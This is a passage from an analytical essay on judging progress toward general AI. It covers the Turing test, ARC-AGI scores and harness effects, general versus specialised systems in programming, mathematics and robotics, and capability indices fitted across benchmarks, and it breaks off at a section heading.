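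Watson was clearly less narrow than Deep Blue. It took questions on any subject its library covered, and engineers could reuse much of the system. But it did only one kind of job, finding short answers to short questions. Advising on a patient requires following a case over time and weighing conflicting evidence, and winning at *Jeopardy!* had not shown that Watson could do either.

### The Turing test

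When Alan Turing proposed this text-chat test in 1950, he predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. The test is attractive because a questioner can bring up any subject, which should soon expose a program with only one skill.

A program can avoid much of the difficulty of Turing's test by playing a character. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for knowing little and writing odd English. It convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London that it was human, just over the 30% that Turing's prediction implies.

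In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a much more careful test. Each questioner held two simultaneous text chats, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Undergraduates and paid online volunteers played 1,023 of these games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. In some games the researchers told the model to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which questioners took each system for the human, as reported in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* and PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

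| System | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

Questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time. They would have picked it 50% of the time if they could not tell the two apart. GPT-4.5 clearly passed by Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he expected.

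The other rows make it hard to treat the pass as a measure of general ability. GPT-4o can write software and summarise legal documents, yet it did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a short description of a character, though its knowledge and reasoning were the same in both columns. Bergen explained that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. The researchers also repeated the test with 15-minute chats and the newer GPT-5, whose rate Particle News gives as 59.3%, slightly above chance.

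So the test mainly measured how human a system seems in a short chat. The system that passed happened to be very general, but the questioners didn't test most of what it could do.

### ARC-AGI

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it with more training data or build it in by hand. He tried to design a test that nobody could pass in either of these ways. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this measure, a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less practice to become good at tasks unlike those it has already seen.

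Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC-AGI, put this into practice. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. A typical one takes a person about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests and has released two harder versions.

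| Version | Released | What the solver must do | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several steps of reasoning | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn to play a game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

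These scores come from different hidden problem sets, with different rules on computing power, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the first version lasted about five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months.

The 2020 winner was narrow in much the same way as Deep Blue. It searched through combinations of operations that people had written for these puzzles. Contest entrants who trained neural networks did better, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Language models that answered immediately did badly regardless of size. The breakthrough was o3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

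On the second version of ARC-AGI, general-purpose models soon outscored the contest entries, which had to run on limited hardware. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle, by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly.

ARC Prize believes these later successes came partly from practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles are then new to the model only in a weak sense. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a test in which Gemini 3 used the phrase "Green (3)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use 3 as the code for green, but nobody had told the model this or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles,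 but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

For the third version ARC Prize therefore switched to small video games and made the hidden ones unlike the public ones. The player isn't told the rules or even the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, it earns

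(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and three times as many earns 11%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck receives 6/15, or 40%, for that game. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried it finished all the levels.

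*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that the best verified score was about 0.5% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The jump looks like the "Sputnik Moment" that Goertzel predicted for tests with unannounced tasks, but the resemblance is partly misleading because squaring in the scoring formula makes slow early progress nearly invisible, and because the July model, despite its low score, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

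OpenAI was puzzled by that contrast and looked at the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. A low score on a task can therefore mislead people about a system, just as a high one can.

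The same two settings explain the gap between Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9%, because the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the software, but the title goes too far, because Astra had already scored 62.7% with the standard harness, about eight times its predecessor's verified 7.78%.

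Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

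Scores have risen since. In the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 81.2%. A fourth version of the benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Bad milestones or moving goalposts?

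One reading of this history is that people kept choosing bad milestones. Each task turned out to be solvable with much narrower abilities than the intelligence it was supposed to reveal, so success was weak evidence of what the whole system could do.

The other reading is that the tasks were reasonable tests and critics unfairly dismissed them once machines passed. The tendency to decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it is called the "AI effect". Hofstadter knew about it, and in the same book as his chess prediction he quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler's quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that chess lost importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and that GPT-4.5's pass in the Turing test barely made the news. A friend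 of the article's author says that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike.

We can decide between the two readings by looking at what else the successful system could do. Deep Blue could only play chess. People who thought less of chess as a sign of intelligence after 1997 had learned that a system could play it well without being generally intelligent, so it would be unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts. Watson could answer questions on many subjects, but adapting it to a different job took years of work.

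Unlike Deep Blue, the language models can do many kinds of task. GPT-4.5 could also translate, write programs and explain tax law. For Astra, AGI Society lists results that OpenAI reported on very different tests, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Some of these scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but a narrow puzzle-solver would score close to zero on all of them. Dismissing Astra's ARC score as another Deep Blue is the mistake that the AI effect describes. Hofstadter avoided that mistake and changed his mind about how far machines were from human thought because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

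A general system can still succeed at a task that doesn't require generality. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public set, which beats many language models. Faisal mentions a similar model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 would therefore have been almost no evidence of generality, but 85% would have been much stronger evidence, since the systems known to have reached it were built on large language models.

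Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, removed parts of a general-purpose open model to fit the contest hardware and tuned the rest for the contest. The resulting system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, but it may be less general than the original model.

Hofstadter thought that beating everyone at chess would be *sufficient* to show general intelligence, and a single narrow chess program proved him wrong. ARC Prize makes a different kind of claim, that success at its games is *necessary* for AGI. On this view, a system that fails the games under fair conditions isn't yet an AGI, but passing them only removes one reason for denying that it is one. ARC Prize had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard when Astra came close.

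The timing of other critics' standards is also worth checking. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued within weeks of o3's success that o3 was not AGI, and proposed a new benchmark. The argument may be right, but a standard proposed just after a success deserves more suspicion than one that already existed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had already published his standard when some executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had named ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability behind it was. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

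## Have general-purpose systems overtaken specialised ones?

If Goertzel and Wigmore's tricky premise is right, then for every task, some simpler specialised program should outperform a partly complete general system. In 2011 no general system was good enough to test this. Language models have since competed with specialised systems in several fields, with results that vary considerably by field.

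### Drexler's forecast of 2019

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) describes a future in which specialised systems stay ahead, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". Broad ability would come from many systems that each do a bounded job, with other systems to coordinate them. A user might see one assistant, but no single system behind it would need to be general.

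Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. Broader services are larger tiles, and a gap marks a service that nobody has built yet. Some services build other services, so a request that falls in a gap can trigger the training of a new service, which fills the gap after a delay. Drexler considers a collection that can keep growing this way to be general intelligence already.

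His main reason was that specialisation has advantages. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because the two have little to do with each other, and companies coordinate the specialists. He expected the same of machines and called generality "a challenge, not a default". He asked why anyone would train a single system both to chat and to drive when researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games.

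Drexler and Goertzel both expected narrow components to do well at single tasks, but they differed on how such components lead to general capability. If it builds up one service at a time, as Drexler proposed, a growing list of completed tasks is a fair measure of progress, but the list shows very little if Goertzel's premise of "tricky cognitive synergy" is right and most of the capability appears only once the components are combined.

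Drexler's own report described a translation network that Google had trained on twelve language pairs. The network came close to the best single-pair networks without needing more parameters. Drexler used Google's translation systems to argue that broad knowledge can safely serve a narrow task, but in hindsight they were also early evidence that one network could do many jobs. AI companies went on to train single large models on text of every kind and then on many sorts of task, and those models now chat, write software and control robots.

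### Programming

The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI turned o1, a general reasoning model, into a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The researchers trained it further on programming problems and designed a contest strategy by hand. For each part of a problem, the system generated 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs the model had written, and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

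The next general model, o3, had no strategy of this kind. The table gives ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competition website.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

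Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. If two competitors differ by d points, the odds that the stronger one finishes ahead are

10^(d/400) to 1

With its specialised training and strategy, o1-ioi had odds of about 22 to 1 of beating plain o1, and o3 had odds of about 19 to 1 of beating o1-ioi. Specialisation therefore improved performance by roughly as much as one generation of general progress.

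At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. The researchers later gave o3 the same six problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. They still generated about a thousand programs per problem, but simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also developed its own way to check a fast program, which was to write a slow, simple one and compare their answers.

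This doesn't show that specialisation is useless. OpenAI could presumably have specialised o3 too, and weaker models still gain from specialisation. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

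o1-ioi is also an odd sort of specialist, since it contains a whole general model. Google's AlphaCode 2, another system for programming contests, had reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. Plain o1 did slightly better than that with no contest strategy at all, although the two estimates come from different contests.

### Mathematics

Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six hard problems for secondary-school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check line by line. AlphaGeometry 2 did only geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some proofs took up to three days of computing, while students get nine hours for all six problems.

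A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, earning 35 points, a gold-medal score. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits.

The two exams had different problems, so the scores of 35 and 28 are only roughly comparable. Google had also given Gemini extra training on proofs and some general hints about olympiad problems. Specialised systems had improved too. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. General models had therefore overtaken the specialised systems of 2024 but only matched the best of 2025.

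General-purpose systems have since moved on to much harder and more varied mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a nearly perfect score on the top tier of FrontierMath. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised system, could not attempt most problems of that kind.

### Robots

Many of today's specialised robot models are adapted from general ones, using a recipe that Google tried in 2023. Specialised systems had seemed less likely to be overtaken in robotics, because language models learn mostly from text and robots need precise movements. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2022 a Google language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm. A year later, Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced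 movements directly.

GPT-6 Astra did without that separate robot model and chose the gripper's exact positions itself. In September 2026 it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. By late November, language models held the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The index uses the same 400-point scale as Codeforces, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about 800 points over π0, the best system of October 2024, means odds of about 100 to 1 in its favour.

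Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and carrying a box to a shelf. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

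GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and the task of fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. These results show how much one general model can do with an unfamiliar body, but not that it beats a specialised robot model. The rankings are better evidence on that question.

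Results on real robots have also improved quickly. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026).

The general models are slow and expensive, which complicates the comparison. Playground reports that on the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, the top language model fully finished about one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot. A factory could reasonably prefer a specialised model that scores lower but reacts in time.

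The newest "general" models may also have had special training. A language model controls a robot by writing code, so Playground compared each model's robot rating with its coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Playground suspects that AI companies have been training their models specifically for robots. If robot training accounts for all 382 points, without it Astra's odds of beating π0 would be about 11 to 1 instead of about 100 to 1. Several systems had reached nearly 20 to 1 earlier in the autumn, so Astra would be behind them.

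I don't think this is enough to defend the tricky premise, because practising on robots doesn't make a model specialised if it can still prove theorems and write software. But the practice makes a high robot score weaker evidence of how well the model would handle a kind of task it had never practised.

### Chess and proteins

Specialised systems are still clearly better at chess. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has a rating above 3,500 on computer rating lists. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, though the two scales don't match exactly. When Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025, o3 won while playing at an amateur standard. Newer models are surely stronger, but Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second and is small enough to run on a phone. A language model that reasons in words can't search nearly that fast, so the engine will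 probably keep its lead. As the tricky premise predicts, a much simpler program does the task much better.

Protein structure prediction is similar. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million conversations with Gemini, more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data, so the two kinds of system complement each other.

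Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold (Abrishami, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*). Biologists use the two for different jobs, so the similar figures don't necessarily mean that general systems are catching up with specialised ones. They use language models for work such as literature review, writing and coding (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

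Acknowledgements also understate how widely language models are used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimated their use from changes in word frequencies and found signs of it in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. Language models may therefore be much more widely used in biology than AlphaFold without being able to replace it.

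Specialised biology models are becoming broader. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model released in December 2025, combined abilities that previously required several separate models, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Drexler's tiles are merging in this field, even though general language models haven't replaced the specialised ones.

Specialised systems do best when their input comes in a fixed format. Stockfish receives a position in chess notation, and AlphaFold receives a sequence. One of the humanoid's ten tasks was to find a checkmate in one move and play it on a physical board. Stockfish would find the move instantly, but it couldn't see the board or pick up the piece. Which system is better at chess therefore depends on how much of the task has already been done for the program.

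### Does the tricky premise survive?

General-purpose systems have not overtaken specialised ones on every task, and the general models that won these comparisons had large gaps in their abilities. One of them, o3, beat a system that OpenAI had built specially for programming contests. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI found that even six leading models, all more capable than o3, could not reliably do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, for which each model received about the same background as a new employee. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret the results.

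Whether language models are integrated systems depends on the definition, so someone could defend the premise by arguing that they aren't. In the broad sense that fits the chess teacher, a language model controlling the humanoid largely qualifies. It looked through the camera, worked out what to do and moved the body. It also had crude memory and learning, though it could only carry notes and code from one attempt to the next. A model that only answers questions in a chat window fits this definition much less well.

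Goertzel means something narrower, a design with several kinds of memory and a learning process for each. Language models don't fit that definition, so their victories aren't evidence about a half-built OpenCog. If this reply is right, systems of Goertzel's kind will lose almost everywhere until they are nearly complete, and language models will cope better with a missing part. The second prediction has some support. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was over a third lower when it couldn't preserve its reasoning between requests, which is a large loss but not a collapse. Nobody has developed a design like OpenCog far enough to test the first.

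Another reply is that language models win only where they already have the components they need. This predicts that on other tasks they will score close to zero for a long time and then improve suddenly. Some robot results fit this prediction. In XDOF's test, no model before GPT-6.2 Astra had unfolded a T-shirt in 143 valid attempts. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks for a year, and then the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months.

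Other tasks improved more gradually. On five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. So there may well be thresholds for particular tasks, as cognitive synergy would suggest, but that is a much weaker claim than the tricky premise.

A third defence is that these models are generalists that call specialised tools, so they should fall behind without them. That is very likely true in chess, where a language model could run Stockfish, and in predicting protein structures. The defence fails for the 2025 mathematics olympiad, where the general models wrote their proofs without a proof checker. In programming, o3 ran its own code, but code execution is a general tool that human contestants also have.

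The evidence from robotics is mixed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that language models completed at most 5.5% of manipulation tasks when they controlled the robot directly, and did far better when they could call on ready-trained robot models. Three months later, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reported a small test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a harder task when it controlled the movements itself, but only 25% of the time on a simpler one when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements. The robots, tasks and tools differed, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest the need for specialised help is shrinking.

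Models can also make their own tools. ARC Prize studied how Astra played its unfamiliar games and found that the model had built custom tools and invented a compact notation for its notes. Astra therefore differs from Hernández-Orallo's "big-switch" machine, which can only choose among programs that its makers have installed.

The last possible defence is that the premise refers to *some* specialised program, perhaps one that nobody has written yet. No comparison could refute the premise on that reading. A version of o3 specialised for contests would probably beat o3, just as o1-ioi beat o1, but it would contain all of o3 and so wouldn't be the much simpler program that Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind.

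Without the claim about every task, their argument no longer rules out a useful halfway test. But it still gives testers good reason to avoid tasks like chess, where a simple program can win, and to look for tasks that only fairly general systems have done well.

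## Do scores on different tasks rise and fall together?

In the comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post, Goertzel claimed that test scores go along with other useful abilities in people but not in AI programs. Anyone with a large table of AI systems' scores can check whether scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together. If they do, each score gives some information about the others, and enough of them may indicate how capable the whole system is. Otherwise, even a long list of scores gives information only about the tasks on it.

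### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Scores on nearly every pair of tests are positively correlated. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Spearman proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explained this pattern.

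To look for such a quantity, an analyst makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each test, and rescales the columns so that every test counts equally. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between people. Factor analysis is similar, but it first sets aside the part of each test's variation that no other test shares. In both methods, a general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

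If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

A share means little unless you know how many tests went into it. Five tests that correlate at 0.5 give a share of 60%, but five uncorrelated tests still give 20%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. General factors from independently built test batteries correlate with one another above 0.95. The general factor also predicts job performance, education and health.

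Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Some think people differ in one underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help one another grow as a child develops. Mutualism resembles Goertzel's cognitive synergy and predicts the same positive correlations as a single capacity would.

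### Models in place of people

Researchers can run the same analysis with AI models as the test-takers. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one strong general factor. They preferred to call it achievement, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced models' benchmark scores to a few principal components. Within a family of similar models, these components rose steadily with the computing power used in training, and the group used them to predict performance on other tasks.

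Later studies have mostly found the same thing. *metabench* covers more than 5,000 models and 28,632 questions from six benchmarks, and concludes from the high correlations that the benchmarks measure a small set of common abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyses the more recent benchmarks in Epoch's collection. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses ten popular benchmarks, while *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses 19 reasoning tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and thousands of models that anyone can download.

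| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that tasks share |

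The methods differ too much for the percentages to be strictly comparable, but in every row one dimension dominates.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models that had taken them, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. Rankings on one benchmark therefore predict rankings on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category, although some pairs had as few as five models in common.

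So Goertzel's statement was fair for the programs he had in mind but is wrong for language models. In most of these analyses the general factor is stronger than in people, partly because the models are a far more varied group. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the much stronger reasoning models of late 2024 and after. A psychologist who gave the same tests to a group of seven-year-olds and professors would also find a very strong general factor.

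### How a capability index is fitted

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, it makes sense to estimate each model's position on it. A capability index is one number for a model's overall ability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Averaging the scores would not work, because models are tested on different benchmarks. A new model might score 40% on a very hard benchmark that nobody ran on older models, while the older models might have scored 90% on an easy one that nobody runs any more.

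Exam boards have the same difficulty when students sit different papers. Many of them use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to whole benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses their approach. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

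expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 10 points below it should score about 27%.

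Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 100.

- Model A takes both benchmarks. It scores 73% on the easier one, so its capability is 110. It scores 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 120.
- Model B takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, which puts its capability at 120.
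- Model C takes only the easier benchmark and also scores 50%, which puts its capability at 100.

B is therefore 20 points ahead of C, although they have no test in common and the same raw score.

Nobody knows these values in advance, and the scores never agree perfectly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. The fit uses only benchmark scores and takes no account of release dates, developers or computing power.

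The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The ranges also give the probability that one model is really ahead of another. Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

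The slopes show why the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. Epoch gives the original ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. By the formula, Astra should score about 99.3% on ARC-AGI and Fable 5.2 about 99.8%, a difference no tester could detect. They should score about 87% and 91% on WeirdML. Their five-point gap on the index barely changes either test's score, though the same gap around 145 would have moved the ARC-AGI score by more than 20 percentage points.

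Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities. They chose one because it was the simplest thing to try, and that choice is worth defending only if the number predicts something.

### Predicting scores that were left out

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. That figure may overstate how well the formula predicts new results, because those benchmark scores also helped to estimate the models' capabilities. Predicting scores left out of the fit is a harder test.

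Ho and colleagues used the index to predict time horizons, which the evaluator METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. The researchers used about 60% of the models to work out how the index relates to the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the other 40%. The index accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had taken both it and METR's tests. Combining many tests therefore predicted performance on much longer jobs, mostly in software, better than a typical single test did.

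*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid individual scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Two dimensions were enough to describe most of the table, and predictions based on them had a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Five well-chosen benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, programming and ARC puzzles, were enough to predict the rest of a model's public scores to within 3.93 points. These errors are about as large as the variation in the measurements themselves, since running the same model again can change a score by 1 to 3 points and changing the harness can change it by more than 5.

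The method also works for benchmarks on which models use tools and act over many steps. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes hiding half of each system's scores on 54 such measures and predicting them from the rest, with a median error of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error varied a lot between measures, though, and was 0.221 on one of them, so some of these benchmarks measure something that the others don't. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* presents a method that used a model's answers to just 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error below 7%.

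Scores on five benchmarks can predict scores on more than a hundred others. This is the strongest evidence that many task scores together can be used to judge general ability, because such prediction would not be possible if abilities were as separate as they were in the programs of 2011.

The researchers who hid scores and then predicted them already knew how other models had done on the same tests. The formula cannot predict a model's score on a test that no model has taken, because nobody knows how hard that test is. For such a test, the index can at most predict the order in which the models should finish.

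The predictions are also less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data* (2025) compares 11 methods of estimating a benchmark score from a sample of its questions. All of them relied heavily on similarity between models and worked best for models like those already tested. Scores would be hardest to predict for a system with a new design, such as a half-built OpenCog, which is the case Goertzel and Wigmore cared about.

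### Size, date and practice

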